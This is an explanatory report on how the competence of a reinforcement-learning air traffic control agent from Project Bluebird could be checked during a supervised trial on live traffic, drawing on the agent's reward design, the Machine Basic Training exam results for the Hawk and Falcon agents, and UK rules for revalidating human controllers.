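# Monitoring a reinforcement-learning air traffic agent's competence during a live trial

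## The agent, the proposed trial and the test that comes before it

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Researchers have tried for more than fifty years to automate some of those decisions. In Britain the main current effort is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the country's leading provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers build software agents that control simulated traffic. One of these agents uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns its decision rule by trial and error in a simulator, guided by numerical rewards.

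Such an agent may pass a test in simulation and start advising a controller who is handling real flights, yet lack an ability that the test didn't require, or lose one when conditions change. Somebody therefore has to keep checking its competence, meaning its ability to control traffic to the required standard across all the conditions it should handle. How to do that is an open question, and understanding it requires some knowledge of what controllers do, how the agent works and what the test covers.

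### Controlling en route traffic

En route control covers the high part of a flight, between the climb from one airport and the descent towards the next. The London Area Control Centre handles much of this work over England. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives the centre's airspace limits as flight levels 195 and 660, or roughly 19,500 and 66,000 feet (a flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet).

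That airspace is divided into sectors, which are adjoining three-dimensional blocks with defined boundaries. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) count 32 basic sectors in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The centre merges them as traffic falls and splits them as it rises, so between 5 and 15 combined sectors are usually open. One tactical controller gives the instructions in each open sector, often with support from a planning controller.

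The tactical controller works by issuing clearances, which are instructions to an aircraft, such as to fly a heading, climb to a level, go direct to a waypoint, adopt a given speed or rate of descent, or contact the next sector. The controller speaks the clearance over the radio, the pilot reads it back, and the controller confirms. The radar picture refreshes every six seconds, and the controller is uncertain of the exact wind, the aircraft's weight, how steeply it will climb and how quickly the pilot will respond.

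Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are inside both limits at once.

Trained controllers work to a harder standard than avoiding a loss of separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes ensured separation, a technique NATS teaches its trainees, in which the controller leaves the traffic at every moment in a state where aircraft will stay apart even if no further clearance follows. For example, an aircraft may need to climb through the level of another whose track it will cross. If the controller clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, the two will stay apart even if the radio fails a second later. The controller could instead clear it all the way up and plan to turn one of the two in a couple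 of minutes. That may well cause no loss of separation, but it is still poor controlling because safety depends on an instruction the controller has yet to give.

Coordination is an agreement between neighbouring sectors on where and at what level one will hand an aircraft over to the other. A controller who delivers an aircraft at the wrong level creates a problem for the controller receiving it.

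Controllers already have software that predicts where aircraft will go and flags possible conflicts. According to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, no system in operation suggests what the controller should do about them, so an agent that recommends clearances would be new.

### How the agent works

The Turing runs an online platform where project teams set out structured arguments that a system has properties such as safety, fairness and explainability. The stated subject of one case study on the platform, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, is whether controllers, developers and regulators can understand why the agent recommends what it does. This report is concerned with the case study's descriptions of the agent and the trial.

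At each time step the agent receives a list of numbers describing the traffic, not a radar image: relative bearings and distances, vertical separations, how far each aircraft has strayed from its planned route, and the time since the last action. Two separate neural networks use these numbers. The policy network, or actor, assigns a probability to each available action, such as a left turn or a climb, and the value network, or critic, produces a single estimate of the reward still to come. The case study specifies two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,320 adjustable parameters, which is very small by current AI standards.

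The agent trains in BluebirdDT, Bluebird's digital twin, which simulates London en route airspace. BluebirdDT can replay recorded or live traffic and simulate how an agent handles it. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). At each step, the agent picks an action at random according to the actor's probabilities, the simulator moves forward, and the agent receives a reward. After many steps, PPO compares the rewards received with the critic's forecast. It makes actions more probable if they did better than forecast and less probable if they did worse. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large change can ruin a policy that was working.

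The reward has three running parts in the case study: stay near the route, keep aircraft apart, and avoid a stream of fussy or contradictory instructions. For exact formulas one has to go to the research paper behind it. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, define each part as a penalty that is zero at best:

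- The route penalty is exp(−(d/6)²) − 1, where d is the distance in nautical miles from the centreline of the route. It is zero on the line, about −0.63 at 6 miles and −0.94 at 10 miles, the edge of the airway.
- The penalty on frequent instructions is n/10 − 1, where n counts the six-second steps since the last action. It fades to zero after a minute.
- The separation penalty is (D/150 − 1) × exp(−(s/5)²), where D is the current distance between two aircraft and s is the closest distance at which the simulator projects they will pass. Two aircraft 50 miles apart and on course to collide incur −0.67 per step. If the projection has them passing 5 miles apart the figure is about −0.25, and at 15 miles it is practically nothing.

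When the task includes avoidance, these parts have weights of 1, 0.3 and 2. At the end of an episode, the agent also earns 5 points for each of three criteria it meets (leaving at the right place and level, staying inside the sector, and using fewer than 30 actions per aircraft) and another 20 for meeting all three. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues chose the weights by trying configurations and seeing which succeeded. Because these terms are all added together, the agent can in principle trade some separation margin for a straighter route, and how much it trades depends on the weights.

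The separation penalty is closer to real controlling than the rewards in much earlier research, which punished only actual losses of separation. It is calculated ahead of time along a projected path, but the NATS assessors want plans that still work if the wind shifts or the pilot is slow. An agent could therefore collect nearly all the available reward and still control in a way that an assessor would fail.

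The agent does not learn during the trial. Its policy, the trained decision rule, is frozen from the first day to the last. When a controller overrides a recommendation, the traffic changes and so do the agent's next inputs, but the rule does not. If results get worse during the trial, learning therefore cannot be the cause, and the cause must lie in the traffic, the data, the people or the surrounding software. The critic also keeps running, and the case study suggests its estimate as a possible warning signal.

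### The trial on paper and the trial in preparation

The case study is a hypothetical trial in a single en route sector in London. The agent follows live traffic there and displays proposed clearances, called recommendations. A licensed controller, called the supervising controller, accepts, modifies or overrides each one. To override a recommendation is to reject it and take another action or none. The supervising controller then talks to the pilots as usual and remains responsible for everything. The agent has no access to the radio, and pilots may not know it exists.

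This pair works under a fair amount of oversight. A dedicated safety officer attends, and the system records every recommendation and response in real time. NATS safety managers and observers from the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, also watch, and an oversight board can continue, modify or halt the trial. The plan also lists continuous monitoring against safety, efficiency and procedural metrics, "periodic human-in-the-loop assessment reviews", and the digital twin running in parallel as a check.

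The case study gives each of these roughly one line and does not specify who would carry out the reviews, how often, on what sample of traffic or against what standard. It acknowledges the gap in a table of stakeholders, where the entry for examiners and training assessors notes that a qualification method exists for the period before the trial but leaves open the question "how should competency be monitored on an ongoing basis during the trial?"

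The case study describes all of this as a plausible near-future scenario. According to the study, the agent and the systems it depends on are currently simulation-based research. There is no established regulatory route for a reinforcement-learning agent to advise controllers on live UK traffic.

Bluebird does plan a trial with live data, but a more cautious one. NATS originally said the project would deliver the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. That came to mean shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live data but its output has no effect on the traffic. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, ahead of Easter 2025, Karp and Iannotta described an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time information about flights and send its instructions to simulated aircraft in the digital twin. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of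 the human controllers at Swanwick, the home of the London centre. No data would flow back into the operations room. The team had several agents and had not yet decided which to use, so even this trial might not involve reinforcement learning. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* relayed the same plan from the Financial Times and gave 2026 as the year the project ends.

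As of early October 2026, there is no published report that the shadow trial has taken place. In January, Keane and colleagues still described it as an aim and said the handling of live one-way data was under development. Pepper and colleagues, an overlapping team presenting at the same conference, described a live feed as something the twin already had. Perhaps the feed existed but the capacity to run an agent on it did not. In March 2026, NATS posted an update on two awards and the project's general ambitions, with no mention of a trial. The trial may still have run, since partial or disappointing results can go unpublished for a long time.

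The closest thing on record to the proposed live trial is a set of sessions with recorded traffic, described by Karp and Iannotta. Bluebird's most advanced agent at the time controlled flights in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed flights in the sector above. The controllers afterwards commented on the agent's work. The Turing called the results promising, but the article gives no figures.

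A successful shadow trial would also give only limited evidence of the agent's competence. Once the agent turns a simulated aircraft that the human controller left alone, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic. From then on, the agent is being tested against the twin's model of how aircraft fly, with live data only at the edges of the sector. Controllers would not have to decide whether to act on the agent's proposals, with a dozen other aircraft on frequency, until the supervised trial in the case study.

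### Machine Basic Training

In the scenario, the agent qualifies for the trial by passing Machine Basic Training (MBT), Bluebird's adaptation of the NATS course for new trainee controllers. The human course lasts five months and includes classroom work and about 30 simulator exercises, in which trainees control traffic in a fictional sector called Medway while someone else plays the pilots. Instructors grade the trainees in six competency areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors.

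The Bluebird team held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to turn this into a test for machines. MBT assesses the first four areas. It leaves out communication because the agent sends its instructions through a software interface, so there is no radio phraseology to judge. Human factors, which for a trainee includes attitude to training and resilience after a mistake, has no obvious machine equivalent yet, and Carvell, Thomas and colleagues leave it to future work.

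The test procedure follows the college's. Developers may run the roughly 30 practice exercises as often as they like. The test uses three further exercises of thirty minutes each, which the team holds back so that nobody can tune an agent to them. An instructor watches each run, writes a detailed report and gives every competency one of four grades, from "Fully Achieved" to "Not Achieved". A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each area. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no numerical pass mark. The assessor looks into every grade below the top one and tends to fail an agent for repeated slips but not for an isolated one.

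An assessor judges competence from ninety minutes of traffic. Training specialists designed the exercises by hand to contain particular conflicts, so they are harder than ninety minutes of ordinary traffic. But coordinations are fixed in advance, so the agent has to meet them without negotiating any. The testers can also switch off the wind if an agent cannot cope with it, and the test excludes resolving a conflict by phoning the neighbouring sector.

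A human trainee who passes Basic may go on to more advanced training but does not start controlling live traffic. The case study moves an agent straight from the machine version of this exam to a working London sector. If anything makes this tolerable, it is the supervising controller.

The published record does not show that the reinforcement-learning agent has passed qualification, although the case study's overview states that it "has completed simulation-based qualification" through MBT. Bluebird held two rounds of MBT, in January and August 2025, and tested two agents, neither of them the reinforcement-learning agent. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts. Falcon, which took part only in January, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for good trajectories. Pepper and colleagues confirm that these two were the ones assessed. Neither passed.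 Hawk came close on its second attempt, when it passed three of the four areas, but assessors found safety unsatisfactory every time. Their comments record repeated failures to ensure separation but no loss of it by either agent, a distinction that a simple count of near misses would have hidden.

The case study is inconsistent about whether the reinforcement-learning agent has passed MBT. Later, it mentions only rules-based and optimisation-based agents as having gone through MBT, and it asks whether the reinforcement-learning agent should face the same framework. The pass is best read as part of the imagined future, like the trial.

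### What the published agent has done

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained their policies in "X-Plus", an artificial sector about 120 nautical miles across with a few crossing routes. They worked on the parts of the job separately.

The route-following tests used two aircraft, which did not have to avoid each other. A policy with no penalty for frequent instructions issued an average of 113 in a thirty-minute episode, and the aircraft zigzagged along the centreline. Adding the penalty reduced the average to 14.5, and the method that gives the paper its title reduced it further, to 7.2. This method uses a wrapper program because the policy can only turn an aircraft by 10 degrees at a time. The wrapper queries the policy repeatedly before the simulated clock advances, then merges the outputs, so seven successive right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees", which is what a controller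 would say.

Climbing and descending had a policy of its own, with a single aircraft and nothing to hit.

The avoidance task, the one that bears on safety, put two aircraft of the same type at 30,000 feet and allowed only heading changes. The policy trained for 2 million steps without the separation penalty, to learn navigation, and then for 30 million with it, which took around 60 hours on a server. It had one loss of separation in 100 test episodes, compared with nine for another policy that could choose from a much larger set of turns.

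As a demonstration that a small set of actions is easier to learn from, which is the paper's thesis, this is decent evidence. As evidence of competence it is thin, and there are several reasons to say so. One loss of separation in 50 simulated hours, with only two aircraft in the sky, is nowhere near an operational standard. The same random process generated the training and the test episodes, so the result says little about unfamiliar situations. The number of instructions also went back up, to an average of 81.2 per episode. That is about 40 per aircraft in half an hour, when the training reward itself treats 30 as too many. (The episode that the paper illustrates, with seven instructions and a comfortable minimum separation of 18 miles, was evidently one of the better ones.)

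The avoidance policy takes only ten numbers as input, four for each aircraft plus the bearing and distance between them. It has no input for a third aircraft or for altitude, so the policy as published could not attempt an MBT exercise. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues say their next step is to combine lateral control, vertical control and avoidance. The agent in the case study handles a whole sector in three dimensions, which is well beyond what the published agent can do.

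### Five ways competence can be missing or lost

Even if a reinforcement-learning agent one day passes the test fairly and enters a supervised trial, it could turn out not to be competent for at least five reasons: a gap that the test never exposed, a change in the traffic or the airspace, degraded input data, a change in the supervising controller's behaviour, or a change of software version. The examples below are hypothetical except for the last.

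An agent can fail in the trial without having deteriorated, because the test may not have exposed a gap in its competence. In MBT, every aircraft has an exit level that is agreed beforehand and achievable by design, so an agent can pass without ever having dealt with a neighbouring sector that changes its mind. Suppose that during the trial the next sector asks for an aircraft 2,000 feet lower than agreed, and the agent keeps recommending a climb to the old level. It was never able to handle such a change, so it would make the same mistake on the first day of the trial as on the last.

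Traffic and airspace change for ordinary reasons. Routes move, airlines switch aircraft types, and the centre may merge the trial sector with its neighbour when traffic is light. Suppose NATS redraws a route, so that two streams of traffic that used to cross in the middle of the sector now cross 15 miles from its edge. Human controllers would get a briefing, but a frozen policy would keep the timing it learned from the old layout and start turning aircraft too late.

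Degraded data can make a good policy fail within seconds. The agent trained on clean, complete inputs, but live radar and flight plan feeds may be late, noisy or missing. According to the case study, the agent and the controller may have no obvious sign of the problem. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each, for example, close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If the feed misses five radar updates in a row, or 30 seconds of data, and keeps supplying the last known positions, the agent overestimates the distance between the jets by 7.5 nautical miles, which is more than the separation minimum.

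The supervising controller is part of the system too. The case study cites decades of research in which effective automation turned active operators into passive monitors, and it identifies the same risk for automation that only advises. Early in the trial, a controller might compare each recommendation with their own plan and issue the good ones within a few seconds. Two months later, reassured by a long run of sensible advice, the same controller might glance at the display less often and issue a turn half a minute after the agent first recommended it. At 450 knots, the aircraft travels nearly four miles during that delay. The agent may revise its advice as the traffic changes, but the aircraft now needs a sharper turn and has a smaller margin. The controller and agent together perform worse than before, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

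Engineers can still change the program around a frozen policy. For instance, the wrapper that merges small turns into large ones halved the number of instructions without changing the trained network, and a different edit could just as easily make the advice worse. A software change has already hurt the performance of one Bluebird agent, though in simulation and with an agent that plans ahead explicitly. Richard Cannon of NATS described the case in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers. In the first round of exams, which he calls a "live trial" although the traffic was simulated, one agent ran too slowly to keep up with an instructor in real time, so the team limited how far ahead it could plan. It then responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon blamed a shortage of processing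 power and considered the underlying design sound. The team made this change before the exam, so assessors could catch its effects. Had they made it after the agent passed, perhaps to speed up a slow display in the control room, the certificate would have applied to a different program from the one giving advice.

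## How human controllers are checked after they qualify

Human controllers can also lose competence after they qualify, so part of their qualification expires under aviation law. The rules are in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the UK kept when it left the EU.

### The unit competence scheme

A controller's licence contains ratings and unit endorsements. A rating covers a type of work. En route controllers in London have a rating for area control with surveillance equipment such as radar. A unit endorsement authorises the holder to work a particular sector, group of sectors or position. A controller endorsed for one group of sectors needs further training and another endorsement to work a different group.

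The endorsement is the part that expires. Every provider has to write a unit competence scheme, which explains how its controllers keep their endorsements, and the Civil Aviation Authority has to approve it. In the UK text as it stood in October 2024, the scheme must stay within these limits:

- An endorsement lasts three years at most.
- A controller may go no more than 90 calendar days without working under the endorsement.
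- The controller must work a minimum number of hours within a set period, which cannot exceed 12 months.
- The controller must take refresher training before the endorsement expires.
- An assessor must find the controller competent, normally in the last three months before expiry.

The regulation doesn't specify the minimum number of hours. Each provider proposes its own minimum and must log every controller's hours. Instructing trainees can count for no more than half of the requirement, presumably because watching someone else control traffic is weaker practice than controlling it.

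A controller whose endorsement lapses must complete the course for it again, including handling live traffic under an instructor. After four years away from a type of work, the controller must also pass an assessment of their old skills before starting that course.

These are UK limits, and EU law has since changed. *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, a page from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, marks older licensing text as applicable only until 3 August 2024. EU law was amended again in 2025, and a summary of that amendment, *Regulation 2025/2143 amending Regulation 2015/340 as regards ATCO CBTA and virtual training*, lists examination and assessment during refresher training among the changes to competence schemes. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the new rules apply only after a delay, to give providers time to adapt.

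### Training for rare events and for changes

Refresher training has to cover standard procedures, human factors, and abnormal and emergency situations. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2024), the UK guidance on applying the regulation, describes abnormal and emergency situations as ones that controllers do not routinely meet and have no automatic skills for, or that are dangerous and need immediate action. Examples would include a radar failure, or an aircraft that loses cabin pressure and dives through the levels below it. A controller can work for years without seeing either, so neither their logged hours nor a good report from a colleague who had watched them on ordinary days would show that they could cope.

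Conversion training is a separate category that prepares controllers for planned changes. When a provider changes the working environment, for example by redrawing routes or replacing a display, it must assess the safety of the change. If the assessment concludes that controllers need training, they must receive it before they work in the new conditions.

### When a controller falls short

Controllers who doubt their ability to work safely must stop and tell their provider. The provider can also stand a controller down if it has doubts. The regulation calls this temporary state "provisional inability", and the licence remains valid throughout. Providers also need a written procedure for taking a controller off duty after an incident.

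The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2018), which the 2024 guidance replaced, barred a controller who failed at revalidation from using the endorsement. An inspector could let the controller retake only the failed part if the retake took place before the endorsement expired. Under the 2024 guidance, a candidate who fails either the practical assessment or the oral examination must retake both. Someone who fails at the first attempt to gain an endorsement must also wait at least 30 days before trying again.

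If a controller's competence is in doubt, the regulator may also provisionally suspend a single endorsement while it investigates. The controller can keep using any other endorsements, but may handle traffic in the affected sector only under an instructor. The controller cannot appeal at this stage, and usually regains the endorsement by completing more training and then passing another assessment.

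### Observation during normal duty and set checks

A provider can assess a controller in two ways. In continuous assessment, an assessor forms a judgement by observing the controller during normal duty, usually on several occasions. A dedicated assessment is a pass-or-fail check on an arranged date. The 2018 guidance reflected both by requiring each scheme to describe how controllers are "monitored or regularly tested".

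Continuous assessment is meant to catch habits, such as giving turn instructions slightly late or skipping parts of the briefing when a colleague takes over the position. One late instruction means little, but late instructions in four sessions out of five suggest a habit. Observation over several weeks also covers quiet periods, busy ones and the last hour of a night shift. However, the assessor can only see how the controller handles situations that arise during the observed sessions, and these may not include an emergency.

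A dedicated assessment forces a decision, even an awkward one that colleagues might otherwise put off for months while each waits for slightly more evidence. The assessment also includes an oral examination, which can cover what the examiner could not observe in the traffic session. The examiner might ask what the controller would have done if a pilot had not answered a call, or why they stopped a climb at one level when a higher one was free. In the UK, the practical part takes place on real traffic. Controllers can use a simulator to demonstrate procedures that did not come up on the day, but only if the regulator approves.

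Both methods rely heavily on the assessor. Under the regulation, assessors need at least two years' experience in the rating and a course in assessment. To revalidate a unit endorsement, they must also have held the same endorsement for at least the past year. This ensures they know the sector, but it also means they usually work alongside the people they assess. The regulation bars people from assessing when their objectivity may be affected. If that leaves nobody suitable, the regulator can authorise an assessor who has an endorsement elsewhere for the same type of work.

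An assessor who works closely with a controller may still miss a change that has affected the whole team. If everyone on a watch has gradually come to accept tighter margins, an assessor from that watch may see nothing unusual in them.

### Surveying normal operations

Doc 9910 from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, describes the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS). Trained observers sit with controllers during ordinary shifts and record threats, errors and how the controllers deal with them. A threat is a complication from outside, such as a thunderstorm, two aircraft with similar callsigns or a late call from the next sector. An error is something the controller does or fails to do, such as missing a pilot's incorrect readback.

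These surveys give the provider a picture of the whole operation and do not grade individual controllers. Participation is voluntary, the records carry no names, and managers may not use them for discipline. Suppose observers find that controllers across a centre miss an incorrect readback in one session out of twenty. Incident reports would not reveal this pattern, because hardly any of these slips would lead to an incident, and individual assessors might each dismiss the one they saw as a bad moment. However, providers seem to have published few detailed results, so it is hard to judge how often a survey finds something they did not already know.

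People may also work differently when they know they are being watched. Hospital staff, for example, wash their hands more often when they can see an auditor. The size of the effect among controllers is unclear. It probably fades over a long session in busy traffic, when controllers have little attention to spare for impressing the observer, and the promise of anonymity in a NOSS gives them less reason to try. The incentive is strongest in a dedicated assessment, because the controller's endorsement depends on the result. Such a check therefore shows what a controller can do, which may differ from how they usually work.

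### What carries over to an agent

Minimum hours guard against fading skill in human controllers. A frozen policy's skill does not fade or improve with time on the job, but 2,000 hours in a sector give the people monitoring the agent more opportunities to find its faults.

Another reason to keep the limit on absence is that procedures and routes may change over three months, whether a controller or an agent is away. After an agent's absence, the provider would have to check what had changed in the airspace, the mix of aircraft, the data feeds and the surrounding software, and whether the policy could still handle the new conditions.

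The hours rule also matters for the supervising controller, whose skill can fade. Because this person issues every clearance, a plain reading of the regulation would count all their time with the agent towards their minimum hours. Yet the work in some ways resembles instructing, which can make up no more than half of that minimum. Suppose a scheme requires 100 hours, and a controller works 80 with the agent and 20 without it. On the plain reading, the controller meets the requirement. If hours with the agent were treated like instructing, only 50 of the 80 would count, for a total of 70. A trial would need a rule on this because it relies on the controller being able to take over.

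A frozen policy can't learn from refresher training, but assessors can still give it the associated checks, such as a simulated radar failure. They have more reason to run this test on an agent than on a controller, since the agent may never have encountered a radar failure in training. If the agent does badly, its developers would have to retrain it or restrict its use, because nobody can talk it through the exercise and send it back to work.

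A controller who learns a new route layout in conversion training keeps nearly everything else they knew. Retraining a neural network on the new layout changes parameters that the network also uses in other situations, so it may get worse at handling situations unrelated to the change. The retrained policy is in effect a new candidate, so the assessment passed before retraining no longer covers it.

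Observation works better for the agent than for a human controller, because the agent cannot behave differently when watched. Nothing in its inputs reveals whether an assessor is present. If the traffic is typical, the assessor sees typical recommendations. The supervising controller's response to them may not be typical, because the controller knows the assessor is there and may examine recommendations more carefully and reject some that would normally be accepted.

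The agent has no equivalent of a human controller's duty to stop when in doubt. It produces a recommendation even when the situation is unlike anything in its training, so engineers have to design and test a separate signal of uncertainty.

An oral examination works only if the candidate can explain a decision, and the policy network only assigns probabilities to actions. Engineers can attach a program that generates reasons, but those reasons may be plausible without matching what the network computed, so a good answer would not be evidence of competence in the way a controller's is. MBT avoids this problem because Carvell, Thomas and colleagues kept only the 39 training objectives that an assessor can judge from practical work. They excluded subjects, such as aviation law, that the college tests in written and oral exams.

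Assessors can't ask the agent what it would have done if the pilot had been slow to turn, but they can partly make up for this by running the same traffic again in the digital twin with a slow pilot. They can repeat this for twenty different delays, whereas a human candidate would remember the exercise by the second run. The results show what the agent does, which is arguably better evidence than a person's account of what they would do. But somebody has to think of each variation first, while a controller who is asked an open question may mention a danger the examiner had not considered.

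The hardest assumption to transfer to a reinforcement-learning agent is that success on one task is evidence of competence at related tasks. An assessor who sees a controller separate two crossing aircraft neatly will expect the controller to respond sensibly when a third appears. That expectation is based on long experience of how people learn and which mistakes tend to occur together. Licensing rules still limit how far assessors can rely on it, because a controller needs a separate endorsement for each sector or group of sectors.

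There is much less experience of this kind with agents, and what exists is not encouraging. In the first round of MBT, the optimisation agent Falcon scored perfectly on coordination but was unsatisfactory in safety, controlling and planning. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues attribute the perfect score to Falcon's design, which requires every solution to meet the agreed exit conditions. Falcon's faultless handovers therefore showed only that this requirement worked, whereas a human trainee's would suggest some grasp of the wider plan for the sector.

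The published reinforcement-learning policies are even narrower, since each was trained for one part of the job. A combined agent that handles a full sector might generalise better, but its developers would have to demonstrate that for each type of situation. An assessor who had watched such an agent resolve fifty conflicts between aircraft in level flight would still need to see how it handles a conflict in which one aircraft is climbing.

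## Periodic reviews by human assessors

Human controllers undergo continuous assessment. The agent's equivalent would be a periodic review, in which assessors grade a sample of its work against the MBT competencies at set intervals during the trial. Nobody has run such a review on live traffic. MBT supplies much of the procedure that the case study leaves open, and the Bluebird team has tested parts of it in simulation.

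### A review, step by step

Suppose that each month someone outside the trial team randomly draws twelve half-hour sessions from that month's recordings for review, in fixed proportions of quiet and busy traffic. If the engineers chose the sessions, they might favour ones that went well, even without meaning to. The engineers can add sessions that worried somebody, but they should keep those results separate, because a batch of troubling sessions will look worse than the month as a whole. A random draw can still miss a rare flaw.

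The assessors then need a briefing. In MBT, instructors learn beforehand which parts of the human syllabus do not apply to the agent. In the trial, assessors would also need to know which clearances the agent can recommend, so that they do not mark it down for never suggesting a speed change. The briefing should leave out the agent's earlier grades, how often controllers overrode it and whether engineers have just changed the software, since any of these could bias the new grade.

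Assessors could watch the traffic live or in BluebirdDT. Pepper and colleagues describe an interface modelled on control-room displays, where an assessor can replay a run, take over an aircraft and inspect the agent's planned manoeuvres, if it supplies any. The reinforcement-learning agent's policy only produces the next action, so the assessor would have to judge its planning from the sequence of recommendations. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance either, but Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers can infer from its past clearances whether it behaves as if it had a plan.

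The supervising controller makes grading harder than in MBT. If the agent recommends a climb through another aircraft's level and the controller rejects it, the session looks safe. The assessor should therefore grade the recommendation before seeing the controller's response, then separately grade how the controller and agent performed together.

Assessors give each competency one of MBT's four grades, with written evidence. "Partly Achieved" for safety is of little use by itself, so the evidence should include the time, the aircraft, the recommendation and what could have gone wrong. An assessor might write that at 10:42 the agent proposed a climb through the level of a crossing aircraft and relied on a later turn to keep the two apart. The form also needs a space for faults in the simulation, because an assessor might otherwise blame the agent for them. Karp and Iannotta report that controllers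 who watched Bluebird's simulations sometimes objected to the twin itself, because a sector had the wrong shape or an aircraft would never have entered where it did.

A second assessor reads all the reports together, looks for repeated faults and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The final step is to compare the month with earlier ones. The grades alone are too coarse for this, because an agent could get noticeably worse and still be graded "Mostly Achieved". If the reports record late turns in two of twelve sessions in March and seven of twelve in May, somebody should investigate, even if the grades are the same in both months.

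### Four kinds of material

During live observation, an assessor sits with the supervising controller and sees how the controller responds to each recommendation, such as whether they study it or glance at it only after deciding on something else. But the assessor can't pause the traffic to think, and the controller knows somebody is watching.

Replaying recorded trial traffic removes both problems. BluebirdDT logs the full state of a run, so several assessors can review the same minute as often as they like. They can also load the traffic at the moment of an override and let simulated aircraft follow the rejected recommendation. The result depends on the twin's model of how aircraft fly, but it lets assessors see a consequence that the controller prevented.

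A recording has to contain both the agent's inputs and the best later reconstruction of where the aircraft really were. If the radar feed froze for 30 seconds and the system stored only the stale positions, an assessor replaying the session would see the same false picture the agent had, and a bad recommendation would look reasonable.

Fresh held-out exercises are simulated exercises that neither the agent nor its developers have seen. NATS training specialists create the ones in MBT, so the supply is limited. BluebirdDT can also generate as many scenarios as assessors want, either from real sector data or from simplified layouts. The user sets the traffic density, the shape of the conflicts, the weather and the conditions at the sector boundary, and a stored random seed lets anyone reproduce the result. An instructor would still have to check that a generated exercise is a fair test.

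Any simulated exercise also relies on aircraft flying realistically, because a small error can remove a conflict or create one. Carvell and colleagues checked this for the three MBT test exercises by feeding trainees' clearances from the college simulator into BluebirdDT. The average errors were below 0.3 nautical miles laterally and 40 feet vertically. In one exercise, the errors for nearly 8% of the aircraft exceeded the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. The team examined those aircraft by hand to make sure the errors had not removed an intended conflict or created a new one.

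Each probe scenario targets one known or suspected weakness. The case study proposes using them to map the agent's limits before the trial, but they would be just as useful during it. Assessors could change an agreed exit level halfway through a flight, since the twin lets users modify coordinations. They could also make the simulated pilot respond slowly or misunderstand a clearance. Running Hawk, a rules-based agent, on the same probe provides a comparison. If Hawk also fails, the situation may simply be hard. Probes involving radio failures or airspace incursions will have to wait, because Pepper and colleagues leave these to future work.

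The table sets these materials against the five ways in which competence can be missing or lost.

| | Live observation | Replay of trial traffic | Fresh exercises | Probe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap the test never exposed | Only if the situation arises | Only if it arose, but in many more sessions | Good chance, within the range of the exercises | Best, if somebody suspects the gap |
| Change in traffic or airspace | Only after the change | By comparing months | Only if they include the change | Before the change takes effect |
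| Degraded data | Seldom visible | If the recording includes true positions | No, the data are clean | By adding delays and gaps |
| Change in the controller's behaviour | Best, though being watched may alter it | Partly, from response times | No, unless a controller takes part | Only with a controller in the simulator |
| New software version | Only if the advice visibly changes | By running both versions on the same traffic | By grading both versions | By repeating the same probes |

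### What assessors found in Hawk and Falcon

So far, the only published results from assessing Bluebird agents this way come from the two rounds of MBT, both in simulation.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

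The written comments are more informative than the verdicts. In January, the assessor noted that Hawk had missed agreed exit levels three times across two exercises. One miss was large enough to involve two other sectors, and Hawk had not tried making the aircraft orbit while it climbed or descended to the right level. The developers then gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

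The January comments also described short-term plans that did not always take account of the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk's logic so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position ahead of time, and the assessor saw it doing so in August.

On safety, a count of losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score of zero. The assessor nevertheless found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the comments list six such failures and one unsafe clearance that it patched up afterwards with headings. (Carvell and colleagues do not say which round the comments on Hawk's safety come from.)

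According to Carvell and colleagues, a single safety error is often enough to lower a grade sharply. That is sensible in an exam, but it makes the grade a poor measure of progress, because an agent that goes from six failures to two may be graded unsatisfactory both times. A periodic review would also need the failure counts from the written reports.

### Why a reused exercise becomes a weaker test

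Hawk's improvement came after its developers read the assessors' reports. Carvell and colleagues refer to a single set of three test exercises, so the August runs probably reused the January exercises. The developers never had access to the exercises, but the reports described what went wrong in them. The changes to Hawk were fairly general, and it very likely did improve, but it is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to new exercises.

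Suppose an agent has 20 weaknesses, and three exercises expose six of them. The developers read the reports and fix those six. The agent then makes no mistakes when it repeats the exercises, although 14 weaknesses remain. Three new exercises that are equally good at finding weaknesses would expose about four of those.

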